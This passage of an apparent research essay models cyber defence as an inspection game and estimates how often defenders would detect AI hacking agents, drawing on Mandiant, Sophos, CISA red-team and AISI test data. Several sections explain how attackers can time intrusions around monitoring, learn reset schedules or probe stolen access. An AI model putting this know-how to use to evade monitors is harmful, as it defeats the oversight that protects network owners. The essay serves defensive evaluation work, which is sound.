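*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) examined enforcers' choices and offenders' beliefs separately in an experiment with 675 participants. One player could take money meant for a charity, while another chose how likely the theft was to be detected. The potential thief knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. Enforcers picked higher detection rates alongside higher penalties, the reverse of Tsebelis's prediction, but only when people had chosen the penalty deliberately, not when a computer drew it at random. Potential thieves expected about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty, and they took the money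 less often when the penalty was high.

The enforcers in this experiment paid for detection before they knew whether there would be a theft, and they earned nothing for catching a thief. They may have cared about the charity or about seeing thieves punished, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the penalty result. It is more useful as evidence about beliefs, because it shows that a defender who invests in monitoring can't count on attackers to infer this from how harsh the law is.

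### Announcing the monitoring rate

So far the attacker has had to guess how much the defender monitors. In 1966 Michael Maschler considered an inspector who announces the inspection rate in advance and is bound by it, an arrangement now called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof for two-by-two games that when the inspector commits to the mixed-equilibrium rate, the other side complies and the inspector is better off than without the commitment.

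In the example, the attacker is indifferent at a monitoring rate of 31.25%, and attacking loses money at any higher rate. The defender can therefore announce a rate slightly above 31.25% and expect no attacks. Its only remaining cost is the monitoring itself, about 0.3125 × 2, or 0.6, compared with an expected loss of 3 without the announcement. The attacker's expected payoff is zero in both cases.

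An announcement also makes the penalty matter again, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's first condition implies. With L at 900, the defender can deter the attacker by monitoring 12.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.25.

Announcing too low a rate can hurt the defender far more than announcing too high a rate. At 30% the attacker still attacks and the defender loses about 49, whereas at 40% the defender loses 0.8. Since nobody knows V and L exactly, a sensible defender would announce a rate well above the calculated one. At 62.5%, twice the calculated rate, the defender loses 1.25 and would also deter attackers with three times as much to gain. Even with constant monitoring the defender loses only 2, which is less than in the mixed equilibrium.

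It is hard to make the announcement believable, because attackers know that once they stay away, the defender would save money by quietly giving up monitoring. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel to decide when to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. A treaty organisation could arrange something like that. A company might sign a long contract with an outside monitoring service or publish independent audit results, but it is unclear how many attackers would read or believe them.

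The monitoring team's incentives can also undermine deterrence. Analysts who are rewarded for each intrusion they catch, and who don't bear the damage, are better off when attacks continue. Munich's treasurer in effect judged the ticket inspectors by their catches, and by that measure a team that deterred everyone would look like a waste of money. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that in a version of the game where the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations.

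### Missed detections and false alarms

So far D has been a single number, but defenders can usually raise it by making their tools more sensitive, which also causes more false alarms. In statistical terms, an inspection tests the hypothesis that nothing illegal has happened. The test can miss a violation, with probability β = 1 − D, or raise a false alarm about harmless behaviour, with probability α. For a given test, lowering β raises α.

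*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir solve this problem. They first fix α and consider only tests with that false alarm rate. The violator will choose the form of violation that is hardest to detect, so the inspector picks the test with the lowest β in that worst case. Repeating this for every α gives a curve of the lowest achievable β. They then put this curve back into the game and find the α that is best for the inspector.

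Suppose, for example, that a monitoring tool gives every event a suspicion score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of harmless events follow a bell curve, and those of attacks follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. Each period contains 1,000 harmless events, and investigating a false alarm costs the defender 0.05, on top of the basic monitoring cost of 2.

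| D | False alarm rate (α) | Total monitoring cost (M) | Loss without announcement | Loss with announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6% | 2.3 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 12.3% | 8.2 | 12.3 | 2.6 |

The most sensitive setting is the worst of the three, because its 123 false alarms take more analyst time than the extra detections are worth. As long as D stays above the deterrence threshold of 0.25, the best setting is the one with the lowest M/D, the cost of monitoring per unit of detection probability. This holds with or without an announcement, because both losses are proportional to M/D.

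With these numbers, alerts are also rarely real. At D = 0.5 without an announcement, the attacker attacks in about one period in eight, and the defender sees about 360 false alarms for every true alert. If an announcement deters all attackers, every alert is false. Analysts who have never seen a real attack may stop taking alerts seriously. Because D depends on the analysts as well as the tool, it would then fall, perhaps below the level at which the announcement works.

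Fear of a false alarm can also delay the response. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which people acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain. They worried far more about punishing an innocent person than about letting a guilty one go. A security team that would have to shut down a company's main server to stop a suspected intruder may well hesitate for similar reasons.

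Avenhaus also considers an inspector who always inspects and announces a value of α. If α is too low, the test misses so many violations that the other side breaks the rules, while a value higher than necessary causes more false alarms without adding deterrence. The best α makes the other side indifferent between violating and complying, in which case it complies. In the bell-curve example, this gives D = 0.25 and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The defender then loses 2.2 per period, compared with 1.6 for the middle row of the table, so the defender does better by using a more sensitive test half of the time.

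An evaluator who reports D should also report α, because any tool can reach D = 1 by raising an alert at every event. α can't be measured on a test network with no ordinary users, because such a network has no harmless events.

### Attackers who don't know the payoffs

The obvious objection is that real attackers don't reason like this. In the formula, the attack rate depends on M and H, but hackers don't know what a company pays its analysts or how much harm early detection averts. Many probably don't calculate their own V and L either.

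Players can get close to the equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. After their experiment, Rauhut and Junker simulated 1,000 potential offenders and 1,000 inspectors who knew only their own payoffs. Each offender tracked how often inspections had occurred, each inspector tracked how often crimes had occurred, and both chose the action that would have had the highest average payoff at those past rates. The crime and inspection rates rose and fell, but their averages were close to the mixed equilibrium. The human players in the experiment behaved more like simulated agents whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance.

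Imitation has a similar effect. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, assume that people copy others who are doing better than they are. In the notation used here, and leaving out constants that set the speed, the attack and monitoring rates in a very large population change as follows:

da/dt ∝ a(1 − a)[V − mD(V + L)]

dm/dt ∝ m(1 − m)[aDH − M]

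Attacks become more common while the monitoring rate m is below its equilibrium value, and monitoring becomes more common while the attack rate a is above its equilibrium value. The two rates therefore circle around the equilibrium without settling there. In the example, a year of data might show attack rates well above or below 5% even if the model were exactly right.

In small populations, the cycle eventually ends because one strategy dies out by chance and nobody is left to copy it from. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that high penalties then do suppress crime, because they make crime more likely to be the strategy that dies out. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also suppressed it, while intermediate penalties were the most dangerous.

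When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. If crime started out below the rate that makes inspections worthwhile, inspectors gave up inspecting, and eventually everyone was a criminal. This outcome depends on inspectors only doing what they have seen a colleague do. A real company can start monitoring again the day after a breach, so the permanent collapse is unlikely to carry over to networks. A temporary collapse is easier to imagine, in which companies cut their security teams after a few quiet years, shortly before attacks pick up.

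The objection weakens some of the model's results more than others. The predicted attack rate of 5% requires both sides to respond to each other's incentives, at least on average and over a long time. The deterrence threshold requires only that attackers have a rough idea of their chances and prefer not to lose. Evaluators can therefore use the threshold with more confidence, and they can measure D, the part of it that depends on the agent.

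## Extending the game to many attempts over time

The one-period game leaves out timing. An attacker can study a network for weeks, strike when nobody seems to be watching and try again if a failed attempt goes unnoticed. A defender who can't read every log has to decide when to inspect them. Several models of this problem support different inspection schedules, some random and some regular. The right choice depends mostly on what the attacker can see and whether old intrusions leave traces.

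### Dresher's game

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The game lasts n periods, and the inspector can inspect in m of them. The other side intends at most one violation and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but can't uncover an earlier one. The other side gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying throughout, and the inspector gets the opposite.

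Take two periods and one inspection. If the inspector uses it in the first period while the violator waits, the second period is unguarded and the violator gains 1. If the inspector saves it, the violator knows that an inspection is coming and complies, for a payoff of 0. The violator's payoffs from the first-period choices are therefore:

| | Violate now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | +1 |
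| Save the inspection | +1 | 0 |

If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability x, violating in that period is worth −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x to the violator, and waiting is worth x. The inspector makes these equal by choosing x = 1/3, which gives the violator an expected payoff of 1/3 either way. By the same reasoning, the violator acts in the first period with probability 1/3. The violation succeeds with probability 4/9, the inspector catches it with probability 1/9, and otherwise the violator never acts.

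Longer games can be solved backwards in the same way, because each choice to wait leads to a game with one period fewer. The violator's payoff, or the value of the game, is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

With ten periods, the violator's expected payoff is 36/56, or 0.64, if there are two inspections and 126/638, or 0.20, if there are five. Even with inspections in half the periods, violating is profitable on average.

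The violator profits at five inspections because it can watch them and is free to call off the violation. If it couldn't see them, the inspector could choose five periods at random, and any violation would have an even chance of escaping, for an average payoff of zero. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis also discuss a version in which the violator must act at some point. Watching the inspections then doesn't help, and the inspector catches the violation with probability m/n. An AI agent ordered to break in is in much the same position. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent times its attack well therefore has to let it decide not to attack.

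The inspector should also save some inspections for later periods. With five inspections for ten periods, the best probability of inspecting in the first period is 0.40, not 0.50, because an unused inspection keeps deterring the violator. With a single inspection for ten periods, the inspector should use it in each of the first nine with probability 1/11 and in the last with probability 2/11. In a test, a schedule that uses all the analysts' time early would leave the agent free to attack at the end.

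Real inspections miss some violations, and Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game for inspections that detect a violation with probability D. If D is above V/(V + L), the deterrence threshold from the one-period game, the solution keeps its form and the violator sometimes doesn't act at all. If D is below the threshold, the violator always acts and is equally likely to do so in any period, and the inspector should spread the inspections evenly. With the earlier payoffs of V = 100 and L = 300, and five inspections in ten periods, the violator expects to gain about 6 if D is 0.8 and 60 if D is 0.2.

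### Several violations

Most intrusions take several risky steps. Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to a violator who intends to commit up to k violations, each with its own reward. The game ends the first time the violator is caught, but the violator keeps the rewards already collected. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb.

The best probability of inspecting depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. The inspector doesn't learn what happened in periods without an inspection, but doesn't need to guess how many violations have already succeeded. When only one violation is intended, the inspector can act as if it is still to come, because nothing the inspector does matters if it has already succeeded.

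A game with three periods, one inspection and rewards and penalties of 1 shows how this works for two violations. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. A violator who intends one violation then expects 1/2 from acting at once and 1/2 from waiting. Suppose the violator now intends a second one:

- After waiting, the second violation pays only if the inspector has used up the inspection, leaving two free periods. This has probability 1/4 and adds 1, so it is worth 1/4.
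- After acting at once, the violator escapes with probability 3/4 and then plays the two-period game above, which is worth 1/3. This also adds 1/4.

Both options improve by the same amount, so the violator remains indifferent between them and the inspector has no reason to change the schedule. Von Stengel proves the result algebraically for any number of violations but has found no intuitive explanation for it.

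The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to its reward. This condition probably doesn't hold in networks, where a spy loses about as much from eviction at the second step as at the twentieth, but gains most of the reward at the end. In the two-period game with reward r and penalty f, the best probability of inspecting in the first period is r/(2r + f), which rises from 0.33 to 0.48 if r grows from 1 to 10 and f stays at 1. A defender should therefore inspect more often when the attacker may be close to something valuable. If a test has no large reward at the end, the evaluator can use one random inspection schedule for every run, regardless of the agent's progress.

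The inspector's best strategy also depends on whether a catch ends the game. Ferguson and Melolidakis analyse a polluter who can keep dumping truckloads of waste after being caught. If the polluter has one truckload for each of 20 days, the inspector has one inspection, and legal disposal costs half as much as being caught, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game, where a catch ends play, the same payoffs would make that probability 1/21. Saving an inspection is much less useful against an attacker who comes back after every eviction.

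### Playing for time

In both games, an inspection can't find an old violation, but an analyst can find last month's intrusion by reading last month's logs. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) therefore uses the time between the start of a violation and its detection as the payoff. This is called dwell time in network security, and investigators measure it in real intrusions.

Avenhaus and Krieger contrast this with critical-time games, in which the inspector wins only by catching the violation before a deadline. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, where the deadline is the time needed to turn material into bomb parts, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. Shortening dwell time from 60 days to 30 makes no difference against a thief who copies a customer database in minutes, but it does matter against a spy who reads a ministry's email, because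 the spy gains more the longer the access lasts.

Suppose the inspector can make one inspection during a year of length T, and a final inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation. The violator can start at once or just after the first inspection. If that inspection takes place at time t and detects with probability D, starting at once gives an average delay of Dt + (1 − D)T, and starting after it gives T − t. The inspector does best by making these equal, so

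t = DT / (1 + D)

and the expected delay is T/(1 + D). With k inspections before the final one, the expected delay is T/(1 + kD). The following table applies this to a year of 365 days.

| Inspections before the final one | Expected delay, D = 0.8 | Expected delay, D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 days | 261 days |
| 11 | 37 days | 68 days |
| 51 | 9 days | 17 days |

When inspections are rare, the agent's detectability D hardly matters, because most detections happen at the final inspection. When inspections are frequent, halving D nearly doubles the dwell time. Only the product kD matters, so a defender can make up for an agent that is half as detectable by inspecting twice as often.

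The same formula gives a condition for deterrence. If the spy gains $1,000 a day and loses $50,000 on detection, spying is worthwhile only if the expected delay before detection exceeds 50 days. Eight inspections a year are enough to deter the spy if D is 0.8, and 16 if D is 0.4. In Avenhaus and Canty's model, false alarms may change the best timing of inspections, but only because they also harm the inspected party. A hacker loses nothing when analysts investigate a harmless event, so the best timing of a single inspection stays the same, though the defender still loses from the false alarm.

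The inspector can announce the dates in advance. The inspections are evenly spaced, but if they sometimes miss a violation, the gap before the final one is longer. Varying the dates around the same averages would change nothing, because a violator who sees each inspection can always start just after it.

Keeping the inspection date secret helps the inspector if the violator can't see inspections or has to fix the starting date in advance. One perfect inspection at a suitably random time during a year of length T then cuts the expected delay before detection from T/2 to T/e, or from 183 days to 134. The inspector never chooses a date in the last 37% of the year, because the final inspection will soon find any violation that starts then.

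Randomness matters more when there are several places to inspect. Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the game for N similar facilities, with a violation in only one of them. The inspection dates can still be public, but the inspector should choose the facility at random each time, and the expected delay becomes NT/(N + kD). If the defender of a network with four similar segments can inspect only one at a time, the expected delay with 11 inspections at D = 0.8 is 114 days, compared with 37 for a single segment. A test designer could similarly fix when analysts look and randomise which machines they examine.

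### FlipIt

In the games so far, only the violator acts in secret. In *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), both sides do. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, and neither knows who is in control until it moves. The attacker's move is a break-in, and the defender's is something like a password reset or a reinstallation. Each side's payoff is the share of time it controls the resource minus the cost of its moves.

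Suppose the attacker and defender each move at regular intervals, starting at independent random moments. A break-in costs the attacker the value of ten days of control, and a reset costs the defender the value of two days. If the defender resets every 20 days, a break-in gives the attacker ten days of control on average, which only just covers its cost. By resetting slightly more often, the defender can deter the attacker entirely, at a cost of about a tenth of the resource's value.

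If AI reduces the cost of a break-in to one day's worth of control, the defender must reset every two days for the same effect. The resets then cost as much as the resource is worth. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make resets cheap, for example by running servers as virtual machines that they can quickly replace with clean copies. The cost of regaining access after a reset is therefore worth measuring in an evaluation, as well as the cost of the first break-in.

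Regular resets work badly if an attacker learns on each move when the defender last reset the system. The attacker can then work out the schedule, strike just after every reset and keep control most of the time. The defender does better by drawing the intervals between resets from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last reset then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker's best reply is to move at regular intervals and ignore the information about past resets. In simulations, the defender did better still by adding a fixed pause after each reset before the random wait.

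Attackers may be able to learn a defender's schedule. *QFlip* (2019) develops a FlipIt player that adapts through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. If an evaluator lets an agent keep notes between runs, the agent could therefore look more capable against a defender that resets at regular intervals than against a less predictable one.

In FlipIt, the attacker loses access when the defender moves but suffers no further penalty, so the game has no equivalent of L. It is a better model of a criminal who can always come back than of a spy who fears exposure. FlipIt also treats the resource as indivisible, a rule that *BG-FlipIn* (2025) states explicitly, whereas an intruder may control half the machines in a network. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes extensions to several resources, in which the attacker needs either all of them or only one.

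### Random or regular inspections

Avenhaus uses inspections over time to illustrate how strongly the best strategy depends on a model's assumptions. The table shows how much that strategy varies.

| Model | What the attacker sees | Best timing for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Dresher, von Stengel | Every inspection | Random, with some inspections held back |
| Playing for time | Every inspection | Evenly spaced, and the dates can be public |
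| Playing for time, hidden inspections | Nothing | Random |
| FlipIt, no feedback | Nothing | Regular, from a random starting point |
| FlipIt, with feedback | The last reset, but only on moving | Random intervals |

Dresher's inspector has to be unpredictable because an inspection catches only what is happening at that moment. If violations leave traces, later inspections can still find them, so the attacker can only delay detection by starting just after an inspection. Test designers should therefore check how long logs are kept. If analysts only watch live activity, their hours should vary from run to run. If they can search complete logs, regular reviews work about as well as unpredictable ones, provided that the agent can tell when a review has taken place.

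In FlipIt, the attacker can't tell whether it still has access, or finds out only by making a move, which lowers its score. Random resets therefore leave the attacker either without access for a while or making moves that lower its score and achieve nothing. If the attacker could check without penalty whether a stolen password still works, random resets would lose much of their benefit, because the attacker could return soon after every reset, whatever the schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues include this kind of check, with little or no penalty, among the extensions that password theft requires, and call it a probe.

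### Where the models fit networks badly

Inspections in these games are occasional, but monitoring software runs all the time, and only the analysts' time is limited. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of periods with a random number of suspicious events, which would be closer to a security team that can investigate only some of its alerts. Dresher's version with tremors already resembles this, except that a hacker usually can't see which alerts the analysts have investigated. With ten alerts, two investigations and payoffs of ±1, hiding the investigations from the attacker lowers the attacker's payoff only from 0.64 to 0.60.

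Continuous monitoring also makes it risky to assume that each inspection has an independent chance of success. If a daily review has an independent 2% chance of finding an intruder each day, detection takes 50 days on average. But software that has no rule for a certain technique will miss it every day. Suppose the review cannot detect half of intrusions and has a 4% chance each day of detecting each of the others. The average chance on the first day is still 2%, but the review finds half the intruders after an average of 25 days and never finds the rest. Pooling different targets distorts pass@k in the same way. An evaluator should therefore estimate D separately for each technique before using it in a formula for many inspections.

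The models also simplify what attackers can see. An intruder notices when a password stops working or a machine goes offline, but not when an analyst reads a log. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a defender who has found an intruder may hide this to keep the intruder from changing tactics before the defender is ready to respond. A test that responds immediately to every detection would give the agent more information than such a defender would.

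The models also mostly leave out learning by the defender. A quiet failure may still leave an alert that nobody recognised as an attack, and after a few of these an analyst may look more closely. Suppose the probability of detection, d, doubles after every quiet failure, until every further failure leads to detection. Agent A from the stopping model, with p = 0.30 and an initial d of 0.30, then succeeds in 43% of campaigns of unlimited length instead of 50%. Agent B, with p = 0.10 and an initial d of 0.02, falls from 83% to 41%, because its advantage depended on making many attempts against a defender who learned nothing from them.

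Doubling is an invented rule, and attackers also learn from failures, which would raise p. Evaluators can estimate the size of both effects by running several attempts against the same network without resetting it, and recording p and d separately for the first attempt, the second, and so on.

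## Estimating detection rates from real intrusions

Evaluators have little data on how often defenders stop AI agents, so they have to estimate d and D from figures collected for other purposes. Companies that investigate break-ins publish how long intruders went unnoticed. Government red teams report whether defenders reacted, and security vendors count how many simulated attacks raise an alert. The resulting estimates of d range from almost zero to 0.80, depending on the source and the type of network.

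### Dwell times in M-Trends 2026

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These workers have an employee's access from the start, so their cases are a poor guide to how long a hacking agent would go unnoticed. The espionage figure is more useful for an evaluator who wants to represent a targeted attacker.

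The rise from 11 to 14 days may reflect a change in the mix of cases, better evasion by attackers, or both, rather than worse defence. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, and a higher proportion of these long cases raises the median even if each type of case stays the same length. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, suggests in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers have become better at evading defences.

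Mandiant also records who first noticed each intrusion.

| Investigations in 2025 | Victim | Outside party | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Ransomware only | 41% | 15% | 44% |

Victims discovered only 43% of intrusions themselves in 2024. In the last column the attacker told the victim, usually to demand money.

### Converting the median to a daily rate

The simplest way to get d from a median is to assume that an intruder faces the same risk of discovery at every moment. If the rate is λ per day, the chance of remaining undiscovered for t days is e^(−λt). This equals one half at 14 days, so

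λ = ln 2 / 14 ≈ 0.05 per day

and the chance of detection within t days is 1 − e^(−λt), or equivalently 1 − 2^(−t/14). The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, or 0.22 days, which gives a 1.1% chance of detection. For the median run of 15.4 hours the chance is 3.1%.

The risk accumulates over a campaign. Ten consecutive 15.4-hour runs take 6.4 days and have a 27% chance of detection. The same calculation with the espionage median gives less than 4%.

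An evaluator who used 1% for d would conclude that detection hardly matters to a fast agent. That conclusion depends on the assumptions that the rate is constant and that only elapsed time affects detection, but the data contradict both.

### Detection depends on what the intruder does

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a median dwell time of about 9 days for intrusions that victims found and 25 days for those that outsiders reported. If victims and outsiders each discovered intrusions at a constant rate, the two medians would be the same, because the odds that a discovery came from the victim rather than an outsider would not change from day to day.

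A constant rate also implies very few long intrusions. If the median is 14 days, only about one intrusion in 420 would last more than 122 days. But half of Mandiant's espionage cases lasted at least that long, and cases involving the stealthy malware BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

A second company's report, Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), analyses 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, with a median dwell time of three days. Where intruders stole data, they typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began, and detection followed only 1.9 hours later. If detection happened at a constant rate, half of the intruders who got as far as stealing data would still have been unnoticed three days later. The theft or the ransom demand that followed probably gave them away. Such a detection comes too late to count towards d if the intruder only wanted the data.

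The time of day may matter too. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware in Sophos's cases outside business hours. Over 14 days, the busy and quiet hours average out, but a five-hour run can fall entirely within one night or one working day.

Because the rate varies, the median is little help in estimating the chance of detection in the first few hours. Half of the intrusions in Mandiant's data were detected within 14 days, but almost all of those detections, or none of them, could have happened in the first five hours. The median alone is therefore consistent with any chance of detection between 0 and 50% for the fastest Zero Energy run.

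A fast agent also does more in each hour. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who used AI agents to do weeks of work in less than 10 hours, using more than 50 known attack techniques. At Mandiant's rate, 10 hours gives a 2% chance of detection. But if detection depends only on the work done, and a human intruder would have needed two weeks to do the same work, the chance is 50%.

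An estimate of 50% is probably too high, because human intruders don't spread their work evenly over two weeks. In Sophos's cases, the median attacker tried to reach Active Directory, the Windows service that controls accounts and permissions, within 3.4 hours. Some later discoveries may also come from events that take time, such as an outsider finding stolen data for sale. But 2% is probably too low for an agent that does weeks of work in a day.

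### Intrusions missing from the data

Only discovered intrusions have a dwell time. Suppose a third of all intrusions are never discovered and the rest are discovered at the constant rate. Defenders would then take 28 days, instead of 14, to discover half of all intrusions. If more than half are never discovered, defenders never reach that point. Nobody knows the real share of undiscovered intrusions, but it is probably higher for spies than for extortionists, who have to reveal themselves to get paid.

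Mandiant's data also lacks very short intrusions. A company that removes an intruder within ten minutes has little reason to hire outside investigators, so its case never reaches Mandiant. Leaving out these cases makes detection look slower than it is, and they fall within the period that matters for a five-hour run.

Investigators may also be unable to tell when an intrusion began. According to Mandiant, companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, which is too short to trace the start of a typical BRICKSTORM case. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. If investigators take the oldest surviving trace as the start, they record a dwell time that is too short.

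### Ransom notes and outside warnings

Mandiant's dwell times end when the victim learns of the intrusion, even if they learn of it from a ransom note. In the stopping model, an attacker who sends a ransom note has usually succeeded. Ransomware accounted for 13% of investigations, and the attacker told the victim in 44% of those, or about 6% of all investigations. The attacker also told the victim in roughly another 8% of investigations, which presumably involved other kinds of extortion, such as threats to publish stolen data.

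An evaluator can make a rough correction by multiplying the daily detection rate by the share of discoveries that are relevant to the test. Leaving out announcements by attackers reduces the rate from 5.0% to 4.3%. A test that simulates only the victim's own security team should also leave out warnings from outsiders, which reduces the rate to 2.6%. The chance of detection during a 15.4-hour run then falls from 3.1% to 1.6%.

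### How much the choice of clients matters

Sophos's median of three days is less than a quarter of Mandiant's, although the two sampling periods overlap for most of 2025. About 84% of Sophos's cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. In 69% of cases, the client was already paying Sophos to monitor its network continuously. In the rest, the client had called for help with an incident.

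The next table applies the constant-rate formula to each group.

| Cases | Median dwell time | Detection in 5 h 18 min | Detection in 15.4 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Mandiant, all | 14 days | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Sophos, called in for an incident | 5 days | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Sophos, continuous monitoring | 2 days | 7.4% | 20% |

The estimates for the same run differ by a factor of more than 50. Some of the difference is due to the attackers, since a spy tries harder to stay hidden than a criminal who is about to lock every machine, and some is due to the monitoring. Sophos's clients with continuous monitoring had a median of two days, compared with five for those without it, though companies that pay for monitoring may also be better defended in other ways.

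The groups' estimates also measure slightly different quantities. Mandiant's clients probably range from having no security staff to having large security teams, so their dwell times reflect d. If a client's network is monitored all the time, the monitoring rate m is close to 1 and the estimate is closer to D.

### CISA's paired exercise

A red-team exercise avoids some of these problems, because the attackers know exactly when they broke in and can report intrusions that nobody noticed. In August 2026 CISA published advisory AA26-237A on two exercises that it had run at the same time with similar techniques, one against a government services body and the other against a water and wastewater operator. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the red team took full control of both Windows networks, but that the defenders at the two organizations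 behaved very differently.

At the government body, the red team sent phishing emails from an internal address and got into four workstations. The security tools raised alerts but rated them medium or low, and thousands of false alarms, many with higher ratings, buried them, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). Staff investigated one server that the red team had used, but they couldn't find out who owned it and closed the alert as a false positive. The organisation had several security teams that couldn't see each other's alerts, and analysts had no written procedure for passing on a suspicion. The red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack. Nobody had, and the organisation learned of it from CISA afterwards.

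At the water operator, three employees clicked malicious links, and each click triggered a medium-severity alert. Staff isolated the three workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut off the red team's access (eWeek, *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*). CISA then switched the exercise to assumed compromise, and the red team found a password stored in plain text and used it to take over the network. The defenders detected the red team again when it reached a gateway to the industrial control systems, and they quarantined that machine.

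The water operator's staff stopped all three break-ins. A team that stops only 37% of break-ins would still stop all three about one time in twenty, so the true rate could be far below 100%. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 4/5, or 0.80. This estimate applies only to break-ins from outside. Zero Energy's runs start from a foothold, and at that stage the operator's defenders didn't prevent the takeover.

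A twenty-minute response is fast enough only if the attacker takes longer to act. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which one criminal group infected a machine for another, and about 70 minutes passed before the second group began working on it by hand. Even the water operator's slowest response would have come before the second group started. An AI agent can begin its next step within seconds, so evaluators should record how far an agent gets before the defenders respond.

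The results of earlier exercises look more like the government body's. In the exercise that CISA published in 2023, defenders noticed nothing. CISA reported that in an exercise published in 2024, the red team also went undetected throughout the first phase, and the organisation could reconstruct the full intrusion only by running diagnostics on all its data. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an organisation that found evidence of the red team's first activity but didn't act on it promptly. Of the five organisations in these exercises, only the water operator quickly cut off the red team's first access. CISA probably publishes the exercises that offer the most lessons, so one in five isn't an estimate for companies in general.

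Averaging detection rates across such different organisations would be misleading anyway. Agent A from the stopping model, with p = 0.30 and d = 0.30, succeeds in at most 50% of campaigns. Suppose instead that d is 0 in half of all networks and 0.60 in the other half. The average d is still 0.30, but the agent eventually succeeds in every network where d is 0 and in a third of those where d is 0.60, or 67% overall. An evaluator should therefore calculate a score for each type of network, then average the scores if they need a single number.

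### How many simulated attacks raise an alert

Five organisations are a small sample, and simulated attacks provide a much larger one. Picus Security sells software that runs harmless copies of known attacks inside its customers' networks and checks how their defences react. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarises the results of more than 338 million simulations between January and June 2026. The customers' systems logged 58% of the attacks, but only 14% led to an alert. The figures in the previous year's report, based on more than 160 million simulations, were 54% and 14% (Picus Security, 2025).

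So about three-quarters of the logged attacks left evidence that drew no one's attention. A defender who regularly searches old logs, like the inspector in "Playing for time", could still find some of these attacks.

If an agent takes ten risky actions and each has an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 78%. Detection also requires an analyst to recognise an alert as part of an attack. The chance of detection is 7% if analysts recognise one alert in 20, and 52% if they recognise half. The government body in CISA's exercise missed every alert and the water operator acted on its first three, so differences between analysts may matter more than differences between tools.

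Because tools miss some techniques every time, the ten chances aren't independent, and the true chance of at least one alert is probably below 78%.

In the simulations, the share of actions blocked also varied widely by type. After an attacker had logged in, defences blocked about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by running a service on it, but only about 10% of attempts to look around the network and collect data. These are not detection rates, since an attacker whose action is blocked may go undetected and try another. Still, a test that gives every action the same chance of detection would probably overstate the risk for an agent that mostly reads files and understate it for one that keeps trying to take over machines.

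Picus sells a remedy for the weaknesses it reports. Its customers also aren't a random sample of companies, since their willingness to pay for such tests suggests that they take security more seriously than most. The simulations replay fixed attacks, whereas an AI agent chooses its next action based on what it finds.

### AI agents as intruders

Most of this evidence concerns human attackers. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and Sophos's responders confirmed only one case of an attacker using generative AI, which involved a deepfake video. Real intrusions by AI agents have since become more common, but few have produced usable data on detection.

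In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of the institute's cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. One model succeeded by combining five separate steps, at a cost of less than £150.

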